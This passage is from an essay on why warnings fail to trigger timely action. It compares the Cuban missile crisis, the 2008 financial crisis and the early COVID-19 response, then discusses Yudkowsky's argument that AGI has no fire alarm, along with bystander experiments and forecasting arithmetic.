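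Kennedy asked whether the missile was ready to fire, and Graybeal said it was not. Only one missile appeared to be in a launching position, and if the crew had already checked its equipment and surveyed the site, it would still need two or three hours. Nobody could tell from the photographs whether the crew had done this.

The missiles' range was also uncertain. Their length of 67 feet matched a missile that could fly up to 700 miles, but if the nose cones were not attached, it also matched one with a range of 1,100 miles. No one had found any nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought it inconceivable that the Soviets would leave warheads in a place without a fence, so he inferred that the missiles would probably not be ready for at least a day or two.

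The CIA never gave Kennedy a definite answer about the warheads. Its analysts eventually decided that the warheads were near the port of Mariel, but this was wrong, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* record that Rusk was not even certain that there were medium-range missiles in Cuba.

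Kennedy's advisers could only guess at Khrushchev's motives. In the excerpt of their discussion in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, they suggested that he wanted to make up for a shortage of long-range missiles, trade Cuba for Berlin, or let Americans feel what it was like to live near an enemy's missiles.

These gaps did not prevent a decision, because the photographs showed missiles in Cuba and Kennedy had already committed himself to a policy on them. On September 4 he had said publicly that the United States would not tolerate missiles there that could reach its territory, and he repeated the commitment on September 13. On October 16 Rusk opened the policy discussion by saying that the United States had to get rid of the base, and the advisers went on to discuss how to do it.

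McNamara said that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because afterward the Americans could not be sure of destroying them all before a launch. Rusk doubted that this was the critical point, since firing even one missile would mean general nuclear war. They did not know when the deadline would fall and disagreed about its importance, but it still made an indefinite delay hard to defend.

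On October 22, Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba, a blockade limited to weapons. On October 28, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. By then, the medium-range missiles were fully operational. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Wohlstetter's comparison

Wohlstetter thought the Americans had been nearly as confused before the missile crisis as before Pearl Harbor. They had plenty of information both times, but they couldn't tell from any single report what was coming. They also explained away awkward facts. Some of the Soviet ships had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo such as missiles. Analysts knew these ships had been built to carry lumber, and they supposed that the Soviet Union was short of ships and was using the ones it could most easily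 spare.

Wohlstetter did not regard this as simple carelessness. She borrowed an argument from the philosophy of science that a single observation never refutes a theory by itself, because people can always keep the theory by changing another belief. An analyst who was sure that Khrushchev would not risk sending missiles could reconcile the lumber ships with that belief without getting any fact wrong.

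The outcomes differed partly because in 1962 the Americans could send a plane to look. They could also choose a mild response. Wohlstetter wrote that Kennedy's action "was sliced very thin." The quarantine kept contact with Soviet forces to a minimum and left room for stronger measures. Officials had worked out a similar series of graded steps for a possible crisis over Berlin. Wohlstetter thought they would have hesitated longer if they had had only drastic measures to choose from. Under the threshold rule for alarms, a milder first step justifies acting on weaker evidence because a false alarm would do less harm.

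Her account is a little generous to the government. She attributed the gap in photography largely to hurricanes and other bad luck, though she suspected that politics played a part. The documents Holland used show that officials caused the gap by deliberately cutting back on photography. It was an excellent way to reduce their uncertainty, but they feared the diplomatic consequences of losing a plane.

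### From BNP Paribas to Bear Stearns

The financial crisis came with much longer warning. American lenders had made millions of risky home loans, and banks had packaged them into securities that investors around the world bought. Many firms bought these securities with loans that lasted only days or weeks. If house prices fell, the securities would lose value, and a firm whose lenders became nervous about them could run out of cash almost overnight.

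On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer put a fair price on the funds' American mortgage securities. Two days earlier, the Federal Reserve had left its interest rate at 5.25% and called inflation its main concern.

The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of the committee's discussions after about five years. On August 10, Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported no sign that the largest and most diversified institutions were having trouble borrowing. Some were receiving money that investors had pulled from riskier places. In December, the chairman, Ben Bernanke, said he did not expect any major financial institution to become insolvent or nearly so.

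Officials cut the interest rate to 2% by the end of April 2008 and created new ways for banks to borrow. But they were responding to a slowing economy and a shortage of cash, and did not expect the largest firms to fail.

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, came close to failing in March 2008. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), written by the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis, traces its collapse. On Monday, March 10, the bank had about $18 billion in cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. On Tuesday the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Bear Stearns, said he was comfortable with the capital of the big investment banks. By Thursday evening the bank had about $2 billion left because lenders and clients were pulling out. The Federal Reserve arranged for JPMorgan Chase to buy the firm and lent about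 $29 billion to make the deal possible.

The near failure showed how another investment bank might collapse, and Lehman Brothers had many of the same weaknesses. But the rescue calmed people. In June, Bernanke said the risk of a substantial downturn appeared to have diminished. At the rate-setting committee's August meeting, the only dissenter wanted a higher interest rate. Economists later dated the start of the recession to December 2007, eight months before that meeting.

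Something similar had happened in September 1962. Richard Lehman suspected that confirming the SA-2 sites had made officials feel less urgency about Cuba, because a known danger is usually less alarming than an unknown one. In both cases, officials who had dealt with a smaller problem felt they understood the larger one.

### Lehman Brothers and the decisions that followed

Over the weekend of September 13, 2008, federal officials met the heads of the big Wall Street firms in New York to look for a buyer for Lehman Brothers. Barclays, a British bank, was interested, but its regulators would not allow an immediate deal. Lehman, which had more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

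Federal officials later said that they had lacked the legal authority to save Lehman Brothers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that this was not the full explanation and that officials had also worried about the political reaction and about encouraging other firms to take reckless risks. It found that they had wrongly assumed the damage would be manageable because investors had had months to prepare.

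The day after the largest bankruptcy in American history, the Federal Reserve's committee still voted unanimously to leave its interest rate at 2%. According to the transcript, James Bullard of the St. Louis reserve bank wanted to wait and see what effect, if any, the bankruptcy had on the economy. Eric Rosengren of the Boston reserve bank called the decision to let the firm fail a calculated bet that would look much worse if investors started a run on money market funds. People use these funds much like bank accounts and expect to get back every dollar they put in.

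Hours later, a large money market fund that had lent to Lehman Brothers announced that its shares were worth only 97 cents, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. That evening, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised banks around the world that it would cover their losses on mortgage securities. On September 18, Bernanke and the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told congressional leaders that they needed money and new powers to stop a collapse.

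Many members of Congress were still not persuaded, and the House rejected the rescue bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index of share prices fell by about 7% that day. The Senate then passed a version with tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits, and the House approved it on October 3 by 263 votes to 171. It is difficult to tell how much of the change in votes was due to the falling market and how much to the added benefits. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate on October 8, more than three weeks after the bankruptcy.

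The failure of Lehman Brothers was therefore a slower trigger than its reputation suggests. It set off further failures that officials and voters could see, and those did much to persuade them to act.

### What made the triggers work

Leaders already understood both kinds of danger. In 1962, nobody had to explain to them why an enemy's missiles close to home were a threat. Bank runs were also familiar, and Bernanke had spent much of his academic career studying those of the Great Depression. Officials took longer to recognize the run in 2008 because the people withdrawing money were mostly professional lenders rather than depositors waiting outside a bank.

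Leaders also trusted the evidence that confirmed each event. In 1962, few of them could read the photographs themselves. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the missile site had looked to him like a field cleared for a farm. They relied on analysts who could measure a trailer and name the missile under the canvas, and skeptics could check the film. The White House had distrusted the CIA's motives in September but did not dismiss this evidence in October. In 2008, a bankruptcy filing and a fund's failure to repay its investors in full were public facts.

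In both crises, a deadline limited how long officials could argue. In 1962 it was the day the missiles in Cuba would become operational. In 2008 financial officials had to reach agreements before markets opened or payments fell due, so they made many of their decisions on Sunday nights. During the preceding year, they had rarely faced a deadline for deciding whether the whole system was in danger.

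Finally, someone in each case had the authority to act. Kennedy could order more flights and move ships without waiting for a vote. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG within a day under an emergency power from the 1930s, but the $700 billion program had to wait two and a half weeks for Congress. The quality of the evidence had little to do with that difference.

Much of this was in place before the events. The photographs forced a decision partly because Kennedy had already said which weapons he would not accept and the navy was ready to enforce a blockade.

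The two triggers differed most in how much harm could still be prevented when they came. Kennedy had his proof before anyone had launched a missile, so he could still prevent the harm he feared. When Lehman Brothers failed, house prices had been falling for about two years, many families had lost their homes, and the recession was nine months old. The rescue probably prevented a much deeper collapse, but unemployment still rose from about 6% in August 2008 to 10% in October 2009.

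## The early warnings of COVID-19

Officials in 1962 and 2008 eventually had one event that forced them to decide, but the warnings about COVID-19 came in a series over ten weeks. They ran from a notice about an unexplained pneumonia on December 30, 2019, to March 11, 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) first called the outbreak a pandemic. WHO had already issued its highest formal alert on January 30, but most governments took no forceful action until March.

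### From an unexplained pneumonia to a published genome

On December 30 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of more than 11 million people, sent hospitals two urgent notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices spread online, and a Chinese business publication confirmed they were genuine. ProMED, a service that specialists use to share news of outbreaks, posted a machine translation. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) mentioned 27 cases, seven of them critical. Most of the cases were linked to one seafood market.

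The ProMED moderator had also handled reports on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2003, and thought the talk on social media strongly resembled the rumors at the start of that outbreak. But the moderator did not know whether anyone had tested the patients for influenza or ruled out Legionnaires' disease. Hospital sources in Wuhan told a reporter that even if this was the SARS virus, China had a mature system for preventing and treating it.

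News of the outbreak spread quickly. WHO learned of it in three ways on December 31, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO's member states had requested. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about the outbreak, WHO's monitoring system picked up the ProMED post, and WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan. WHO alerted all governments on January 5.

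Some of China's neighbors had started earlier. Officials in Hong Kong and Taiwan were telling the public about the cluster by December 31, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019). Hong Kong had written to its physicians by January 3, and ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020) covered its response along with Singapore's. Hong Kong also asked for reports of sick people who had recently been to Wuhan, and ProMED counted 30 of them by noon on January 7. The city did not confirm its first case until later that month, so its early monitoring produced a run of false alarms, which did little harm.

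On January 5, ProMED relayed news that investigators had ruled out both SARS and MERS, another dangerous coronavirus disease. This meant that the patients had something nobody could yet identify, although the news could sound reassuring. The same day, scientists in Shanghai submitted the complete genome of a new coronavirus to a public database, and it became public on January 11, according to the Independent Panel. WHO (2020) gave the publication date as January 12 in a timeline it later replaced.

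Laboratories anywhere could now design a test for the virus, and WHO published the first protocol on January 13. The genome showed that the virus was new, but not how easily it spread or how many people it would kill.

### Evidence of spread between people

In late December, doctors in Wuhan examined a family in which the mother had visited the seafood market. Her husband and son had not, yet their chest scans showed similar patterns. The Independent Panel concluded that by the end of the month there were signs that people were probably infecting one another, but no definitive proof.

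On January 12, WHO's *COVID-19* (2020) reported 41 confirmed cases, no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". WHO added that it was reassured by the quality of China's investigation. The statement about transmission was accurate about the evidence, but a busy official could easily read it to mean that the virus did not spread between people, which two weeks of investigating a few dozen patients could not have established.

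Thailand confirmed the first case outside China the next day, in a woman who had traveled from Wuhan on January 8. On January 17, Natsuko Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London published an estimate of the size of Wuhan's outbreak, based on the first three cases abroad. About 3,300 people a day flew from Wuhan to other countries, out of 19 million who used its airport. If each infected person could travel for about ten days before the illness was detected, roughly 1 in 575 would be detected abroad. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 cases in Wuhan by January 12, when the official count was 41. Because the estimate relied on only three cases, its margin of error ran from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was about ten times the official count.

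WHO's language changed slowly. According to its timeline, WHO (2020), the organization told reporters on January 14 that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", and tweeted the same day that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. On January 20, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers.

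China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on January 23, when it had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths. Other governments could have inferred from such a drastic response that China probably believed the real problem was much larger. They could also have concluded that China might contain the outbreak by itself. Some began to screen travelers, but few prepared for the virus to spread at home.

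### The divided committee and the emergency declaration

Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on how countries report and handle outbreaks, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of outside experts advises the director-general first. When the committee met on January 22 and 23, the regulations allowed only two answers, emergency or no emergency.

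By then the committee knew that people were infecting one another, that China had 557 confirmed cases and that a quarter of them were severe. The statement published afterward (WHO, 2020) gave a preliminary estimate that each infected person infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. This range left the outbreak's future size very uncertain. If the rate stayed constant, one case would lead to about 29 new infections in the tenth round at the low estimate and about 9,500 at the high one.

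The committee's members split equally on whether to declare an emergency, with several saying it was too early. The committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Independent Panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first day of the meeting.

A week later, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. The case count had grown nearly fourteenfold, although some of the increase probably came from wider testing. The committee now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, declared one on January 30. Eighteen other countries had reported cases but no deaths. Their total was 98 cases according to WHO's timeline and 83 according to the committee's statement.

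The committee wrote in WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. It recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), the United States declared its own public health emergency on January 31 and barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the preceding 14 days. The ban was quick and conspicuous, but it could not find infections already inside the country.

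### February and the word "pandemic"

On February 4, Tedros urged governments to use a "window of opportunity" while there were only 176 known cases outside China. The figure was accurate but misleading, because most countries were testing only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so they were unlikely to detect spread among people who hadn't traveled. No one knew either how often infected people without symptoms passed the virus on, which mattered because officials had contained SARS largely by isolating people who were visibly ill.

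On February 24, the leaders of a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was not ready, "in mindset and materially", for the measures China had used. By March 11, there were more than 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and 4,291 people had died. Tedros then called the outbreak a pandemic and expressed concern about both the spread of the disease and "the alarming levels of inaction" (WHO, 2020).

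He also told governments that the word "pandemic" did not change what they should do. The regulations did not define a pandemic at the time, so the announcement had no legal effect. Still, many governments took it more seriously than the formal emergency declaration.

### Why the formal alarm did not force action

The Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month". It found that only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response after the January 30 declaration, some of them before they had a confirmed case. Most others took concerted action only in March, when the virus was spreading widely at home or nearby, or when their hospitals had begun to fill.

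The Panel gave two explanations. Governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Both problems arose even though any health ministry could read the case counts, the genome and the committee's advice.

The declaration was also weaker than its name suggests. Governments were free to ignore the recommendations that came with it. The committee asked people to see it "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China", which was diplomatic but hardly conveyed that other countries were in danger. It was also the sixth such declaration since 2009. Two earlier ones, for polio and for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were still in force, and most rich countries had not needed to change anything at home because of them. A health minister in Europe could reasonably have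 expected the same of the sixth.

The declaration was common knowledge, but it set no deadline and left each government to decide what response was sufficient. If most were waiting, a leader who also waited would not look negligent.

### What triggered the early and late responses

Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore acted on the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia. SARS had hit the region hard in 2003, and the Independent Panel found that the countries SARS affected most had since set up central health agencies and clear chains of command for outbreaks. South Korea had suffered a deadly outbreak of MERS in 2015. On January 27, 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, its health officials met with medical companies and asked them to develop tests. These governments saw the same reports as other governments, but they had a recent outbreak to compare them with and people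 whose job was to respond.

Vaccine developers moved early too. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was sponsoring vaccine candidates by January 20, when there were fewer than 600 cases worldwide. Governments and charities had created the fund after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. If the outbreak had faded, the fund would have lost some research money, the kind of risk its founders had set it up to take.

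Italy closed off several northern towns in late February after doctors found that the virus was spreading there. It extended the restrictions to the whole country on March 9, as northern hospitals were running out of room. Britain ordered people to stay at home on March 23, after watching Italy's hospitals for weeks. The trigger for both governments was harm that had already occurred, either at home or in a similar country. WHO first used the word "pandemic" in mid-March, so it is hard to say how much the word added to the effect of the images from Italian hospitals.

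The Panel compared 28 countries with death rates ranging from the best to the worst. It found that those that recognized the threat early and reacted comprehensively did much better. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing, because many of the countries that acted early also had better contact-tracing systems and more public experience with epidemics. Some countries that acted later with a well-coordinated response also succeeded.

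The Panel went further and concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the Panel based this conclusion on the low number of deaths in several countries that acted immediately after the January declaration. Those countries show that a government could protect its own people. They are much weaker evidence that the pandemic could have been prevented, because that would have required nearly every government to do the same, including many with little capacity to test.

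### The arithmetic of delay

Waiting is especially costly when a danger grows exponentially. Suppose that 100 people are infected today and the number doubles every three days. After *t* days the total is:

*N*(*t*) = 100 × 2^(*t*/3)

Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the total reaches 100 × 1,024, or about 102,000.

Now suppose an infection takes 12 days to appear in official figures, because people need time to fall ill, get tested and receive a result. Today's report then shows how many people were infected four doublings ago, which is one sixteenth (1/2⁴) of the present number. On day 30, a minister would read that 6,400 people were infected when the actual number was 102,400.

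This calculation assumes a constant doubling time, no measures or immunity that slow the virus, and a system that reports every infection after exactly 12 days. Real outbreaks are less regular, and many infections in early 2020 were never reported, so the official count could be even further from the true number of infections.

A doubling time of three days was somewhat fast for the reported cases. On March 11, Tedros said that cases outside China had increased thirteenfold in two weeks, which means they doubled about every 3.8 days. Between January 30 and February 4, they rose from 98 to 176, a doubling time of about six days. Changes in testing affect both figures. The result depends heavily on the rate:

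| Doubling time | 100 infections after 30 days | Share visible with a 12-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | about 102,000 | one sixteenth |
| 3.8 days | about 24,000 | one ninth |
| 6 days | 3,200 | one quarter |

A lag also means that more people are infected than a threshold based on reported cases suggests. If infections double every three days, a government that decides to act at 100 reported cases will act when 1,600 people are infected. To act at 100 infections, it would have to move after about six reports, when the outbreak would look trivial and a strong response would seem absurd.

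The lag also makes a successful response look like a failure. If a lockdown stopped all new infections at once, the reported total would still grow sixteenfold over the next 12 days. Leaders would have to defend a costly policy while the figures seemed to show that it wasn't working.

In the Pearl Harbor example, an analyst could wait a day for better intelligence with little expected harm. With COVID-19, waiting two weeks would multiply the number of infections by about 25. AI progress could pose a similar problem if capabilities compounded while outsiders saw only systems that companies had built months earlier, though AI capabilities might not grow at such a steady rate.

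### The case for waiting

Most disease clusters that cause alarm do not become pandemics. The ProMED notice of December 30 ended with a list of earlier posts, whose numbering shows that the service published at least 167 about MERS in 2015 alone. MERS killed many of the people it infected but never spread widely around the world. By January 2020, few people would still have listened to someone who had called for drastic measures after every such report.

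Drastic measures also do harm, and they don't always work. Tedros acknowledged on March 11 that the restrictions in Italy, Iran and South Korea were taking a heavy toll on their societies and economies. The Independent Panel cites an analysis of more than 80 countries, which found that limits on movement failed to reduce cases in places where many people worked informally, since people without savings cannot stay at home for long.

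A decade earlier, WHO had been through a bitter dispute over whether it had overreacted to a new H1N1 influenza virus. It declared its first international emergency over the virus in April 2009 and a pandemic in June. Its definition of a pandemic required the virus to have spread widely but not to be severe. Governments ordered large quantities of vaccine, but most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and some countries were left with millions of unused doses.

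In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without justification. It also criticized WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, because some experts on influenza had worked for companies that sold vaccines or antiviral drugs. In 2011, an independent review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported finding no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions. But it agreed that WHO should have explained its definition better and paid more attention to severity.

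It is only partly fair to call 2009 a false alarm, because WHO was right that the virus would spread around the world. The public judged WHO by how severe the pandemic was. A 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus killed about 280,000 people in its first year, some 15 times the number that laboratories had confirmed.

This experience plausibly made WHO more cautious in 2020, but there is little direct evidence that it did. According to the World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus is officially a pandemic* (2020), WHO had been reluctant to use the word "pandemic" because it did not want to cause panic. Tedros warned that misusing the word could create unreasonable fear or persuade people that the fight was already lost.

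These arguments are good reasons for not closing cities in the first week of January. They are a much weaker defense of inaction in February, when governments knew that the virus spread between people and had killed hundreds. Governments could also have taken many steps short of a lockdown. Under the cost rule for alerts, even a modest chance of a pandemic would have justified ordering masks and expanding testing. If no pandemic had followed, a country that ordered early would have had spare masks. In early February, Tedros was already warning of delays of four to six months in supplies of masks and protective suits.

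The Independent Panel proposed that when a new virus causes respiratory infections, officials should assume that people can pass it on until evidence shows otherwise. This assumption would sometimes be wrong, so the rule is easier to defend for mild precautions than for disruptive ones. The Panel also admitted that its judgments benefited from hindsight.

### The graded alarm

WHO's member states agreed to amend the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The new rules took effect on September 19, 2025, the date of a news agency report in Quick News Africa's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). The United States had rejected the amendments that July. The main change to the alarm is a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

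- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those countries to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and better coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The phrase "high risk" allows WHO to use the top level before most of the harm has occurred. But the committee of January 2020 had asked for an intermediate step to warn governments without declaring a full emergency. The reform instead added a level above the existing emergency. Experts who could not agree on an ordinary emergency on January 23 would probably not have agreed on a pandemic emergency either. WHO might have declared the new level in late February or March, replacing an informal word with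 a legal term.

WHO had to choose between the two levels in May 2026, when Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that on May 17 Tedros declared an international emergency but found that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he said it was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee's advice followed in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), dated May 22, so a split among its experts could not have delayed the declaration as one had in January 2020.

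The faster declaration did not bring the epidemic under control everywhere. Uganda had no new cases after July 16, but the committee described the rapid growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as "of grave concern" in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in August. By November 17 that country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases. WHO kept the emergency in force and named worsening insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo received the same alarm on the same day, so the difference in their outcomes must have had other causes, such as the size of each outbreak and how safely health workers could reach the sick.

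## The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, argued that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make everyone accept that the time to act had come. AGI is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He called the missing event a fire alarm. Something similar happened with COVID-19. By February 2020 every health ministry could read the same case counts, and most still waited. Yudkowsky's essay begins with a psychology experiment about smoke.

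### The smoke-filled room

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about student life in a big city. While the students filled out a questionnaire in a waiting room, white smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The psychologists watched through a one-way window. They stopped the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of someone first noticing it, by which time the smoke was thick enough to obscure the students' view.

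Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. The rest sat in groups of three students, none of whom knew about the experiment.

| People in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

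If three students had each behaved as they would alone, the chance that none of them would report the smoke would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so someone should have reported it in about 98% of the groups.

The students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking foolish. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, quotes their explanations in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021). Many thought the smoke was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

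Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to appear calm while looking to the others to judge the danger, so everyone mistook the others' composure for a sign that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment, arguing that people hesitate because they fear looking cowardly.

Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because people also hesitate when nobody can see them. In another of the two psychologists' experiments, students sat in separate rooms and heard over an intercom someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it. Each student in the second group could suppose that someone else was already helping. A public alarm can correct false calm and remove embarrassment,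 but it does less to stop people from assuming that someone else is handling the problem. WHO found this when it declared an emergency and left each government to decide who should do what.

### Bystanders in obvious danger

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a later analysis of 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 people, confirmed that people were on average less likely to help when others were present. The difference was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous or an attacker was there. In an earlier experiment, described in *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006), the presence of another bystander reduced helping when the danger was low but made little difference when it was high. This may be because people recognize a dangerous situation as an emergency faster and more clearly.

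Bystanders to real street fights behave even less like the people in the smoke-filled room. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), typically three or four did. Help was more likely when more people were present.

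This is compatible with the laboratory results, which mostly concern whether a given person helps. Suppose a lone witness helps half the time and each witness in a crowd of ten helps a fifth of the time. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The evidence of an AI takeoff would probably be more like smoke than a street fight, because people could honestly disagree about what it was. One helper can make a large difference in a fight, and one student could have ended the smoke experiment by walking down the hall to report the smoke. AI researchers have been reporting possible warning signs for years, but no organization is responsible for responding to them.

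### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky observed that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people will leave a building for an alarm when they might have sat through the smoke. He concluded that the alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

He then asked whether experts could provide a similar alarm for AI, and doubted it because experts have often misjudged breakthroughs just before they came. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one in Chicago in 1942.

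These examples are memorable partly because the forecasts were all wrong in the same direction. AI researchers have also expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Fermi's estimate was also not bad. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the chance at ten percent, their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that this was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Under the threshold rule for alarms, a ten percent chance of an atomic bomb would have justified a great deal of preparation.

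Yudkowsky also argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, while most experts judge from what they know themselves. When Fermi's reactor was nearly ready, a physicist outside the project could still have thought it was decades away. Experts also tend to judge a task by how hard it is with today's tools, though tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.

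He also thought many confident forecasts had little reasoning behind them. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. Their examples were a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and a program scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, roughly when the two years ran out.

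A survey of 352 researchers gave him further evidence. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance of it happening within about 45 years. A separate group answered a nearly identical question about every occupation, and their figure was more than 120 years. One reader offered a more charitable explanation, which was that the second group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, and this may have pushed their final answer later. Either way, a forecast that shifts by 75 years depending on how the question is asked would be a poor alarm.

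Finally, Yudkowsky considered what leading scientists said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or being impressed by an AI in conversation. He thought these signs would appear only at the very end, so people who waited for a sign everyone agreed on would wait until it was too late. He accepted that there would be evidence, but thought it would always be open to dispute.

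He offered a test for anyone who felt too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and that everyone else believes this too and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier in that scenario, uncertainty about the date was not the real reason for the reluctance.

### Why a forecast can stay the same until the event

A reader replied to the essay with the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Someone doing this should expect to need 20 rolls, and will still correctly expect to need 20 more just before the successful roll.

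Let *p* be the chance of success on each roll and *E* the expected number of rolls. The first roll always counts as one, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves the player back at the start:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*

If an event has a constant probability *p* of happening each year, the expected wait stays at 1/*p* years until it happens, no matter how many years have already passed. If AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, competent forecasters would say "20 years on average" every year, right up to the year it arrived. That forecast implies a 40% chance of arrival within ten years, so it is less comforting than it sounds.

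Forecasters may even become calmer as time passes. Suppose they think the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200. Their expected wait is 110 rolls. After 20 failures, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the die has 20 sides to about 28%, and the expected wait rises to about 149 rolls. If the die does have 20 sides, each failure will have made them calmer even though the chance on the next roll is still 1 in 20.

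Some processes do give warning. If a technology needs ten advances in a row, and each has an even chance of coming in a given year, the expected wait starts at 20 years and falls to two when only one advance remains. AI lies somewhere between the two examples. It has visibly advanced, but there is no agreed list of the steps that remain. A government that waits for experts to say "two years" before it acts may therefore never get that warning.

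### Chess, Go and ChatGPT

AI has already reached several milestones that people once expected only near the arrival of AGI. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a single game to IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought after all. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, largely by examining about 200 million positions per second, but it could do little besides play chess.

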